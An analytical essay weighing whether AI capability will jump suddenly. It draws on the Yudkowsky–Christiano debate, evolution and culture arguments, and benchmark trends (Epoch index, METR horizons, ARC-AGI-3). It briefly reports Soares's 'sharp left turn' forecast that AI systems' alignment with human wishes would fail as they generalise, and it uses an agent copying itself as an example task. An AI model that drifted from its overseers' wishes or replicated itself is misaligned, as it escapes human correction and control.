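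Yudkowsky's inference establishes that extra brain tissue kept providing a net fitness benefit through much of hominin evolution. It also counts against the idea that each improvement in intelligence needs an exponentially larger brain, since a fourfold increase in brain size was enough to get from *Australopithecus*-like apes to us. It doesn't show why the extra tissue helped or how much of the benefit came from better algorithms, and Yudkowsky himself says it reveals very little about quantities.

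Another reason he thinks algorithms were important is that natural selection can change the size of an organ quite fast. If a fourfold increase in brain size were all it took to make a human, he would expect it to have taken much less than millions of years. This is plausible, but scarce food and the difficulty of giving birth to large-headed babies could also have slowed the growth. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall that lived in Indonesia between about 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, is better evidence. It made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 ml, no larger than that of an *Australopithecus*. Brain size alone cannot explain this ability, though the species may have inherited some of its skills from larger-brained ancestors.

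Yudkowsky also accepts that human achievements such as landing on the Moon exaggerate the difference between one human brain and one chimpanzee brain, because there are many more humans and they can talk and write. The ability to accumulate knowledge may have been a one-time gain that larger or better brains would not repeat. He replies that chimpanzees able to transfer skills directly between brains would probably still never understand linear algebra, even in a million years. If so, accumulating knowledge required both a way to share it and a mind able to understand it, and we cannot sensibly assign each a fixed percentage of the credit.

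## Whether AI development would repeat what happened in human evolution

Chimpanzee brains share most of their design with human brains, but chimpanzees have almost none of the effect on the world that humans do. Natural selection changes a species a few genes at a time, and it favoured genes in apes only for what they did in the lives of apes. A modest number of further changes then produced an animal that can master chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics, which none of its early ancestors practised. In his argument about AI, Yudkowsky infers from this that a small change to a mind can sometimes make it able to master many new fields at once, so mind designs that allow this must exist.

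That is an inference about which designs are possible. The argument about speed also depends on its third premise, that AI development resembles human evolution in whatever made so small a change so powerful. If the premise is false, developers might reach the same designs through a long series of ordinary improvements, each a little more useful than the last.

### What natural selection rewarded

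Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, made an influential objection to this premise. Any process that improves something step by step selects for whatever it rewards. Natural selection rewarded the ancestors of chimpanzees for leaving descendants, which depended on finding food, staying safe and getting on with other apes, but not on technology or science. In a passage that Richard Ngo quotes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Christiano argues that we should therefore not be surprised if some simple changes would make a chimpanzee much better at technology. The two sets of skills overlap only enough for humans to have appeared eventually.

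Simple improvements can accumulate unused when natural selection doesn't favor them. Suppose ten different changes would each double an animal's ability to build technology, and one becomes possible every 500,000 years. If natural selection favored this ability all along, the ability would double every 500,000 years. If it favored only other traits, none of the changes would spread, and after five million years all ten would be available. Once selection began to favor technology, they could spread one after another, and the ability would rise about 1,000-fold in a short time.

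AI companies want useful systems, and they judge each new system by how useful it is compared with the last. Christiano expects them to adopt each improvement as it becomes available, so usefulness should rise steadily. He accepts that features nobody is selecting for can change rapidly, and says this happens all the time in ordinary technology.

Christiano gives two reasons why natural selection may not have favoured the abilities behind technology, even though it always favours survival and reproduction and technology has greatly helped with both. First, natural selection cannot favour a trait because distant descendants will benefit. Second, it acts mostly on individuals, while the benefits of shared knowledge go mostly to the group. Suppose an ape could teach ten neighbours a better way to open nuts. The ape loses two meals by teaching, and each neighbour gains one. The group is eight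 meals better off, but the teacher is two meals worse off, so the habit of teaching would tend to die out.

Ngo points out that many animals have evolved altruistic habits despite this problem, perhaps starting among relatives. If the ten neighbours were the teacher's full siblings, who share half its genes, their ten meals would do as much to spread those genes as five extra meals for the teacher. The teacher loses only two meals, so the habit would spread. The problem therefore makes culture harder to evolve but doesn't by itself explain why only humans built so much on it.

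AI Impacts makes the same objection as Christiano and infers that if evolution had selected for human-like success from the start, there would probably have been animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat worse at everything. The equivalent for AI would be small, cheap systems with weaker versions of most human abilities. Small language models look rather like this, since they can write, translate and program, but less well than large ones.

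Another version of the evolutionary argument rests on brain size. If roughly three times as many neurons turned an ape into a human, then tripling the size of an AI system, which developers can do whenever they buy enough chips, might produce a similar leap. AI Impacts replies that if extra hardware brought such large gains, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it long before they reached human level, since they would be unlikely to ignore such an obvious opportunity. The reply is weaker if a new method suddenly makes extra hardware much more valuable.

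AI Impacts would take the evolutionary argument more seriously if individual humans turned out to be far better than apes at kinds of thinking that natural selection had plausibly favored all along. The comparison of toddlers with chimpanzees provides little evidence of this, since the children did no better than the chimpanzees at the physical skills that apes have always needed.

### Why the right target may not be enough

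Yudkowsky worked through Christiano's post in September 2021, in a written exchange that Christiano then joined. Yudkowsky conceded Christiano's point that, since natural selection was not aiming for general ability, the path should look at least somewhat different when engineers do aim for it. But he saw no reason why a different path had to be smooth. He thought Christiano had shown only that the circumstances differed, and had then gone back to assuming that progress is smooth by default.

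Christiano assumes by default that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first and has nearly as much effect. Yudkowsky doubts that having nearly the same ingredients produces nearly the same effect. He could not think of a company that had 95% of Amazon's ideas a little earlier and reached a tenth of its value, or a cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions.

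Yudkowsky's best example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split others. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the one before, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 generations, but if each is 1.001 times as large, it grows about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky says the builders did have a pile that almost worked, but only about an hour before they had one that worked.

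The reactor is a problem for Christiano's argument because its builders were aiming for a chain reaction and still got a sudden result, since the physics involved a threshold. However, a pile just below that threshold is almost useless as a source of power, while AI systems well below human ability already have many paying customers. AI could still reach a threshold later, but the technology would already be useful by then.

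The two men came closer to agreeing on what happens when AI first becomes general, meaning able to learn more or less anything. Christiano argued that developers would value this so highly that they would accept a slow and expensive system to get it, so the first general AI would be weaker than a human. Yudkowsky called this very plausible. But he thought a company with such a promising result might give the system 100 times as much computing power, whereas natural selection could not make a brain 100 times larger in a few months. He saw no reason why the system should take five more years to become dangerous.

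Yudkowsky also challenged Christiano's side to describe an AI system that was general enough to have a huge economic effect but not general enough to improve itself or master everything else. He said nobody had described one concretely. The AI agents of 2026 partly answer him. They can do many kinds of work, though unevenly, and people use them widely, but their effect on world output has been far smaller than Christiano's slow takeoff requires. This is evidence for Christiano's account of which systems come first. It is not conclusive, because Yudkowsky allowed in 2021 that the usual training method might progress more smoothly for a while before somebody came across a deeper kind of generality.

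### Could engineers miss something simple?

Before Yudkowsky replied to Christiano's objection, Ngo had examined it in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and thought it depended on two questions: whether simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. Ngo put the chance of a yes at 50% for the first question and 30% for the second.

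He also considered why no other species has anything like human culture, and gave a rough probability that each of three explanations was the most important:

| Explanation | Ngo's probability | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Skills such as language and teaching are not very useful to animals with less general and social ability than humans | 40% | A jump is more likely |
| Natural selection did not directly favour these skills in such animals | 45% | Christiano is right about the selection target |
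| These skills are too complex for such animals to acquire | 15% | A jump is more likely |

Ngo's case for the explanation in the top row rests partly on Lewis and Laland's finding that small gains in the accuracy of copying can greatly enrich a culture. If culture suddenly becomes much more useful once other abilities are good enough, that is because of how minds work, and the same could happen with AI. One of his readers doubted that the effect would be so sudden. Catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house, so a species whose copying slowly improved would reach the accuracy needed for one skill after another, and its total number of skills might grow without a jump. Ngo thought this was a good point, but noted that accuracy matters more when later skills build on earlier ones.

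Another reader multiplied Ngo's probabilities for the two main questions, 0.5 and 0.3, to get a 15% chance that Christiano's objection succeeds, assuming that it needs a yes to both and that the answers are independent. But Ngo said he had moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because each further step into a debate like this one leaves out more of what matters and makes it less likely that the argument is about the right thing.

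Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought both questions missed the point. He said that simple changes to a chimpanzee-like animal obviously existed, since otherwise humans would not have evolved. He also thought it didn't matter much how clever engineers were compared with natural selection. Even if engineers were just as blind, they would still judge AI systems by usefulness, and he would still expect usefulness to rise without a jump.

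Shah compared this to a physicist who takes up abstract algebra mid-career and learns it unusually fast. A graph of the physicist's skill at algebra would show a sudden leap, even though their skill at physics had improved steadily. It would be odd to say that the physicist had been learning algebra badly until then, because they had not been trying to learn it. He argued that it is similarly misleading to say that natural selection overlooked culture.

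Ngo responded with a thought experiment. He asked whether progress would be much smoother than ours was if someone bred monkeys for many generations, always choosing the ones that seemed to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah thought it would, as long as the breeder could reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking it wouldn't. The thought experiment isolates their disagreement because the breeder selects for progress towards a technological civilisation, which natural selection did not do. If the monkeys would still make a sudden leap, Christiano's explanation of the human case is wrong.

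The experiment would take far too long to run, but AI developers are doing something similar. Ngo gives several reasons why they might still leave a simple improvement unused for years. Researchers can neglect a good idea because it is unfashionable, as many did with neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about an early type. Ngo also doubts that anyone would have predicted the gains from cultural learning before seeing an example of it. And engineers understand the inner workings of neural networks much less well than those of most machines, which makes it harder to work out what is missing.

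A neglected idea might cause a bigger jump if developers had a great deal more computing power by the time they found it. Whether it does depends on how ideas and computing power combine:

| What the new idea does | Gain if found at 100 units of computing power | Gain if found at 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the equivalent of 200 units | 3 times | 1.02 times |
| Makes every unit three times as effective | 3 times | 3 times |
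| Makes ability grow in proportion to computing power instead of its square root | 10 times | 100 times |

Ngo suspects that progress used to resemble the top row, when experts wrote much of their own knowledge into each program, and that ideas now mostly help developers get more out of their computers. Such an idea is more disruptive when discovered late only if it also changes how well a system uses extra computing power, as in the bottom row. An idea that just triples the value of every unit of computing power is worth the same number of doublings whenever it is discovered.

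Ngo's most persuasive point is that developers may be unable to select for what they want. A company that wants an AI system to do original science might find exam answers much easier to mark, so it would train the system to give good exam answers and hope that scientific ability followed. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, acquired many of its skills this way, as by-products of training to predict text. An ability that developers want but cannot measure could lag behind and then improve suddenly, for much the same reason that technology did among apes.

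Christiano answers that developers and customers also compare finished systems. If one model passes exams but is no use in a laboratory, scientists will notice and prefer another. Ngo admits that such problems had not yet affected the field as a whole, though he expects them to grow as systems become more sophisticated. He also gives a reason to expect AI to be steadily useful even if developers miss important ideas. A wild animal has to do everything for itself, but people can fill in for whatever an AI system does badly, so a system can be useful long before it has a full set of abilities.

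### AI systems start with human culture

In 2022 Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, predicted a change in AI that he called the "sharp left turn". He expected AI systems at some point to start working well in areas far beyond their training, including areas that would let them reshape the world as humans, unlike chimpanzees, can. He also thought that whatever had kept their behaviour in line with human wishes would not carry over.

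Pope (2023) argued in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human case does not support such a prediction. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies, and only the slow change in the species' genes carries over. Pope thinks humans leapt ahead because culture let each generation keep part of what the last one had learned. On this account, brains did not need to get much better at that moment, because they had always learned quickly.

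He starts his estimate of the effect by assuming that a brain updates itself twice a second. Over a 20-year generation, a brain then updates about 1.2 billion times, while the species' genes update once. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn outlives them, culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

Pope sees no comparable waste in AI training. To recreate it, a company would have to train a vast number of models from scratch, delete each one, and make only a tiny adjustment to the next batch. Companies instead spend most of their computing power on one large training run and keep the result. OpenAI, for example, could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from test models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power.

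Developers usually train a new model from scratch, which loses some of the effort that went into the old one, but the loss is small because each new model is so much larger. Suppose every model uses four times as much computing power as the one before. All the earlier models together used ¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = ⅓ as much as the newest. Even if a company could carry over everything those models had learned, the gain would be equivalent to about a third more computing power, whereas Pope estimates that human culture gained a factor of 100,000.

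Language models also learn from the written record of human culture from the beginning. A model doesn't need thousands of generations to discover arithmetic, law and chemistry, because people have already written them down. AI systems have therefore already received the gain that Pope thinks lifted humans above the apes.

Pope's essay won first prize in an Open Philanthropy competition, which prompted a critical reply, *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, that disputes the biology. Animals have many ways of passing on more than genes. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers leave dams behind for the next generation. In monkeys, about a tenth of the neurons in two brain areas respond both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do the same, which should make imitation easier. If passing on learning brings such enormous benefits and so many animals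 can do it, it is strange that only humans have gained them.

Pope's own figures make the puzzle harder to solve. They imply that an animal that passed on one millionth of its learning would still have a culture that advanced about 1,200 times as fast as its genes. Yet chimpanzees pass on dozens of traditions, and their culture has hardly advanced. Pope could answer that young chimpanzees mostly relearn what their elders already knew, so nearly all new discoveries are still lost when the discoverer dies. That is plausible, but we would still need to explain what allowed humans to keep adding to what they knew.

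*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* suggests that culture may be a second kind of evolution, with ideas in place of genes. It would have begun when people passed each useful idea on to more than one other person on average, so that ideas could spread, vary and improve. To show how abrupt this might have been, the reply describes an imaginary world in which anyone who repeats the right 128 bits, about sixteen letters of text, can cast a spell that makes them 50% fitter. Apes there might have had more than enough memory for the spell for millions of years, but they would have benefited only once one of them happened to say the words.

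Nobody knows whether the real history was anything like this. Modern humans are unusually good at absorbing knowledge, but culture has been shaping human genes for about 10,000 generations, so this talent may be a result of culture rather than its cause. The reply compares the mistake of assuming the talent came first to explaining how dogs came from wolves by supposing that ancestral chihuahuas had a surplus of loyalty. It casts doubt on strong conclusions in either direction, including confident claims that AI will make a similar leap.

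Pope concludes that once we understand what caused the human jump, and can see that the cause is absent from AI, we should stop using evolution to forecast AI. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most historical comparisons, since the exact mechanism behind a past event rarely applies to AI. The objection goes a little too far, because if we knew that the sole cause of the human jump was absent from AI, we could learn nothing more about AI from the jump. But we don't know this, so Pope's argument is a good reason to trust the comparison less, not to ignore it.

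### New ways to keep what AI systems learn

Even if AI cannot repeat the human gain from culture, it might make a similar gain elsewhere. Pope looked for wasted learning in how companies train AI, but there may be more of it in how people use AI. Suppose a company runs a million copies of an agent for ten hours a day, and each copy forgets what it learned when its task ends. The copies lose ten million hours of experience every day, equal to 125 human careers of 80,000 hours each. Much of this experience would be repetitive, and companies can already train later models on records of earlier work. Still, a method that reliably turned such experience into lasting skill would end a waste that looks similar to the one Pope describes in animals.

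A comment on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* identifies learning without outside help as the ability that language models basically lack. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, became stronger the longer it trained, and a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. Language models, by contrast, can work with whatever is in front of them, but the comment says that no one knows how to let them keep improving their own connections without limit.

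Developers have since begun to train models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. One participant in the debate suggested that this should partly revive the comparison with evolution. A model may take thousands of steps on a single problem, after which training adjusts its connections slightly and the reasoning disappears, rather like a lifetime of learning followed by a small genetic change. The resemblance is limited because the adjustment makes the steps that worked more likely next time, whereas an animal's genes never absorb what it learned so directly.

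AI systems could also become much better at sharing knowledge. To pass a skill from one model to another, developers commonly have the skilled model write a huge number of examples in ordinary language, then train the other model on them. In the discussion under *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, one participant mentions a proposal by Drexler for AI systems to exchange knowledge in a form closer to their internal one. This might be far more efficient than human language. Christiano's objection applies here, because better sharing is an obvious thing to work on. If sharing is valuable and many companies are trying to improve it, they will probably do so in stages.

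Human culture could even make an eventual jump larger. Early humans had to invent nearly everything they knew, which took hundreds of thousands of years. *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds* distinguishes how well someone can learn from how much they have learned. A Stone Age child might have had almost the same potential as a modern one, but would have grown up with far fewer skills. An AI system that suddenly learned much better than its predecessors would already have a large body of recorded human knowledge to learn from, so its abilities could catch up with its potential almost at once. Inheriting human culture therefore removes one cause of a jump in AI, but also removes the long delay that followed the jump in humans.

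In January 2025, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes tried to find a better comparison than evolution. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he replaces natural selection with an intelligent designer called Ev, who sets up the first humans and leaves them alone for 100,000 years. Their brains stay basically the same while they go from stone tools to nuclear weapons. Byrnes uses "sharp left turn" for the point at which AI systems become able to keep learning in this open-ended way. He distinguishes this change from making models larger and from using AI to automate AI research.

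This story shifts the focus from how much learning is wasted to how much supervision there is. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, which compares the positions of Soares, Pope and Byrnes, treats Ev's absence as equivalent to the wasted learning in Pope's account. A developer who tests an AI system every day has many more chances than Ev to notice a change. But a company might leave its system alone for long periods if that made the system more productive, and a fast system could learn a lot in a week.

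Byrnes has kept this view as AI agents have improved. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* took place after Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had surprised the interviewer by how capable and cooperative it had become. Byrnes still expected a different kind of AI, closer in design to the brain, to follow the present one. If he is right, steady progress in language models is little evidence of how suddenly the next kind will arrive. This also makes his forecast hard to test, since almost any amount of smooth progress is compatible with a jump from a kind of AI that does not yet exist.

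### How much the human case should change a forecast

The disagreement is mainly about the third premise. Christiano, Yudkowsky and Pope all accept that humans became much more powerful than other apes in a short time, in evolutionary terms. They disagree about why a small change had such a large effect, and whether the same cause is present in AI development. Christiano thinks the cause was that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to develop technology, while Pope thinks it was that knowledge was lost when individuals died. Yudkowsky thinks the human leap shows something about minds in general that would also apply to AI.

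Christiano's post also contains a way to work out how much this matters. Consider the hypothesis that intelligence tends to jump even when engineers aim straight for it. If it is true, a jump in human evolution was to be expected. But natural selection might have produced one even if the hypothesis is false, because of its different target or the loss of learning at death. The more likely that is, the less the human case tells us. For someone who starts by giving the hypothesis a 20% chance, and who treats the human jump as certain if it is true, the effect is as follows:

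| Chance of a human jump if the hypothesis is false | Revised chance that the hypothesis is true |
|---|---|
| 80% | 24% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 10% | 71% |

Yudkowsky's position belongs near the bottom of the table, since he thinks explanations made up to excuse an awkward fact usually deserve little credit. Christiano's belongs near the top. The top half seems more reasonable for a neutral reader, because both special explanations rest on real differences between natural selection and engineering. Natural selection did not reward science, and most of what animals learn dies with them. Neither explanation is certain, so the chance should still go up a little.

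A neutral reader should therefore raise their estimate of a sudden jump in AI somewhat, perhaps from one chance in five to between one in four and one in three. The starting figure is only an illustration, and readers who start elsewhere should move by a similar proportion. The human case is evidence that some small changes to a mind can have enormous effects, but it is almost no help in predicting when developers might find one. Ngo adds that Christiano's supposedly slow takeoff is much faster than most people expect, so he thinks comparing both men's forecasts with the mainstream would be more useful than comparing them with each other.

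## What measurements of AI capability show about jumps

Comparisons with apes are indirect evidence about whether AI capability jumps. Years of language model test results are more direct evidence, but they are easy to misread because the same improvement can look sudden on one measure and gradual on another.

### How scoring can create a jump

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave this debate its main term in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and inferred that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on tasks such as multi-step reasoning and some kinds of programming, models do no better than guessing until they reach a certain size, and then do far better. If these jumps were real, they would support the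 argument about speed, because AI would have thresholds that nobody could predict.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from how the models were scored. According to the summary in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they argued that a model's chance of reasoning correctly can rise smoothly while an all-or-nothing score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When they plotted results on measures that register small improvements, progress was mostly smooth.

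Success on a whole task can rise much faster than accuracy on each step, as with an agent trying to copy itself, and the rise is steeper when the task has more steps. If a model must get 30 independent steps right, raising its accuracy per step from 90% to 99% increases its success rate from about 4% (0.9³⁰) to 74% (0.99³⁰).

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 30-step task | Length of task completed half the time |
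|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 0% | 1 step |
| 80% | 0.1% | 3 steps |
| 90% | 4% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 21% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 74% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 97% | 693 steps |

All three columns describe the same models. In the last three rows, accuracy per step rises more and more slowly towards a limit. Success on the 30-step task jumps, while the length of task the models can complete grows about tenfold each time the error rate falls by 90%.

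This is a good answer to the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable, since anyone who tracked accuracy per step could have predicted the jump. But the jump still matters, because a customer who needs all 30 steps done correctly has little use for a model that succeeds 4% of the time and may pay well for one that succeeds 74% of the time. Similarly, horses could lose their work suddenly after a long and steady fall in the cost of the machine.

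A pass mark has a similar effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a score that rises smoothly with model size. The test reports only whether the score is above a fixed mark, so the reported result goes from 0 to 1 at a single point. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) notes that a steep curve can also look like a break when researchers have only a few points on it. If a company goes straight from a model with 90% accuracy to one with 99%, nobody can test the models in between.

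### How scoring can hide a jump

Averages can make a real jump look routine. Suppose 80% of a test's questions are easy and 20% are hard, and the best model gets 90% of the easy ones and none of the hard ones, for a total of 72%. If its successor does equally well on the easy ones and gets 60% of the hard ones, the total rises only to 84%. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking easy and hard questions separately.

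Smooth measures can mislead too. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) criticises the Brier score, a smooth measure that Schaeffer and colleagues had used. It adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives and the correct ones, so lower is better. On a test with four options and the correct answers spread evenly among them, a model that always puts 100% on the first option averages 1.5, while one that always puts 25% on each option averages 0.75. The second score is half the first, but neither model does better than chance at picking the right answer. Because the score can improve before a model has learned anything about the task, it can hide the point at which learning starts.

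Du and colleagues think the sudden rises are real. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that abilities appear when a model's training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls to a tipping point, and that this tipping point still shows up when abilities are scored on a continuous scale. Loss falls predictably as models get larger, so a developer could forecast when a model would reach a given loss. It would be much harder to forecast which abilities would appear beyond a tipping point that no model had yet passed.

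Some thresholds do exist in simple cases. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a model can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers, the stages through which it processes text. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports abrupt changes that appear together in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. So not every jump comes from how models are scored, as Schaeffer and colleagues accepted. But these results come from one artificial problem and some small models, so they are weak evidence for a threshold that would transform a large model.

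Jumps on different tests may also share a cause. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still finds abrupt improvements on particular tasks. But *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* cites Lu and colleagues, who attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. If they are right, one improvement in learning from examples could have raised scores on many tests at once.

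### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The argument about speed depends on a jump in general ability, which no single test can measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

Indexes of this kind estimate a model's ability and a test's difficulty together. For a related index of mathematics, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses this formula:

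chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. If *a* is 1, a model two units below a question's difficulty has a 12% chance of answering correctly, a model level with it has a 50% chance, and a model two units above it has an 88% chance. If all the questions in a test are about equally hard, a small gain in ability can take a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. The index converts that large rise in score back into the small gain in ability that caused it.

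Progress on the index has sped up. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the record score from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the lines meet on 8 April 2024, and the record rises by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards. These figures are uncertain because only 17 models set records in that period. Epoch's 90% ranges are 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

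Because Epoch required the two lines to meet, this method could detect a change in the rate of progress but not a sudden jump. In its April 2026 report, Epoch dropped that requirement and compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later results. On three of the four measures, the best fit was one line for reasoning models, which reason at length before they answer, and a separate line for other models. The reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models.

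It takes time to tell a step from a faster trend. Suppose an index has been rising by 6 points a year. After six months, a single step of 5 points on top of that trend would leave it 8 points higher, and a switch to 14 points a year would leave it 7 points higher. After two years, the step would leave it 17 points higher and the faster trend 28.

Epoch AI finds that the record score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. This comparison probably overstates the effect of reasoning somewhat, because companies that shifted their effort to reasoning models had less incentive to improve the others. Epoch also warns that developers began using more computing power to run their models, and more reinforcement learning to train them, at about the same time. The data don't show how much each change contributed, and several smoothly accelerating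 curves fit almost as well as two straight lines.

### How far ahead of its trend was o1-preview?

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. In Epoch's 2026 table of models, o1-preview scores 135.77. The size of a discontinuity, measured in years of past progress, depends on which past period we compare it with.

One possible trend runs from GPT-4, which scored 126.19 in March 2023, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130.00 in June 2024. The record rose by 3.81 points in 1.27 years, or 3.0 points a year. At that rate, it would have reached 130.7 when o1-preview was released 84 days later. Instead, o1-preview scored 5.1 points above that, equal to 1.7 years of progress at the earlier rate.

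Another trend starts from Claude 3 Opus, which narrowly beat GPT-4 with a score of 126.51 in February 2024. The record rose 11.4 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1-preview was only about three months ahead of that trend. Extending Epoch's longer trend of 8.3 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives a lead between the other two estimates.

| Trend | Points a year | Predicted score | o1-preview's lead |
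|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 130.7 | 1.7 years |
| Epoch's trend before April 2024 | 8.3 | 131.9 | 5.5 months |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4 | 132.6 | 3.3 months |

The slowest trend includes a plateau during GPT-4's long lead. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that no later model has led the index for nearly as long, and Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 by only a third of a point. Since then, the median lead has lasted about seven weeks. Including the plateau makes o1-preview look more exceptional because it lowers the predicted score and makes each point above that prediction equal to four months of progress instead of one.

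Neither choice of trend is obviously right. The trend from Claude 3 Opus leaves out the plateau but covers less than four months, which is too short to establish a trend. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% range for o1-preview is 132.2 to 139.3, so the model could be six months to almost three years ahead of the trend from GPT-4. Against the trend from Claude 3 Opus, it could be anywhere from slightly behind to seven months ahead. These ranges leave out the uncertainty in the earlier scores. With scores from an older edition of Epoch's data, o1-preview is 1.4 years ahead of the trend from GPT-4 and just under three months ahead of the trend from Claude 3 Opus.

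Steps between one model and the next are normal. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) cites a study by Sood and Tellis of 14 technologies, whose performance tended to rise in steps with slower periods in between. But the steps in late 2024 were unusually large for AI. o1-mini, which scored slightly higher than o1-preview, raised the record by 6.6 points, and the full o1 raised it by another 6.0 that December. No other model between GPT-4 and June 2026 raised it by more than 3.2.

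After those two steps, the record rose by about 13 points a year until June 2026, far faster than in the year before o1-preview. This supports Epoch's finding of a step followed by a faster trend. The step was still small by the standards of AI Impacts, whose survey counted only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress on the previous trend. At 14 points a year, a jump that large would now take 140 points, more than the gap between the weakest chatbot of 2023 in Epoch's table and the best model of September 2026. When a trend is this fast, even an advance of great practical importance may be only a few months ahead of it.

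### METR's time horizons

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI agents can do. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on a range of tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that it completes with a 50% success rate. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, fits a curve relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and takes the horizon from the point where the curve crosses 50%.

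OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. After METR updated its tasks, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

Steady doubling has no jump in it at either pace, though it looks like an explosion on a graph with a linear scale. The 30-step example shows how ordinary progress can produce this doubling. If the error rate per step keeps halving at regular intervals, the horizon keeps doubling.

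By this measure, o1-preview was not a jump. In Epoch's copy of METR's earlier results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 19 minutes in June 2024, and o1-preview had a horizon of 22 minutes in September. If horizons doubled every seven months, the September figure would have been about 25 minutes. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, reached 30 minutes a month later. These estimates are rough, and the range for o1-preview runs from 12 to 41 minutes. Still, the effect was clear on one broad measure and missing from another, which makes it hard to argue that AI passed a general threshold in September 2024.

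METR's measure has since reached its limit. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes the original tasks as software and research work that takes people between one second and 16 hours. If a model completes 60% of even the longest tasks, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is longer than any in the set, and METR has to extrapolate. Globaia reports that the best horizon was roughly 17 hours in April 2026, and that METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. A model might now be far ahead of the trend without METR being able to tell.

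### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

The sharpest recent rise came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and goal, and win in few moves. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, the best model when the test was released in March 2026, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for the new model.

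ARC Prize published a second score for Astra on the same day, 99.9%. The difference came from the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a harness as the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what it remembers. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. Changing the harness added 37 points, slightly more than the 33 points between Claude Opus 5 and Astra in the standard one. Comparing July's 30% with September's 99.9% would therefore count a change in the test conditions as progress in the model.

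How surprising the like-for-like rise was depends on the curve we expect. From Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, to Claude Opus 5 in July, the score rose by about 5 points a month. A straight line through those two results reaches 37% in early September, so Astra was almost five months ahead of that line.

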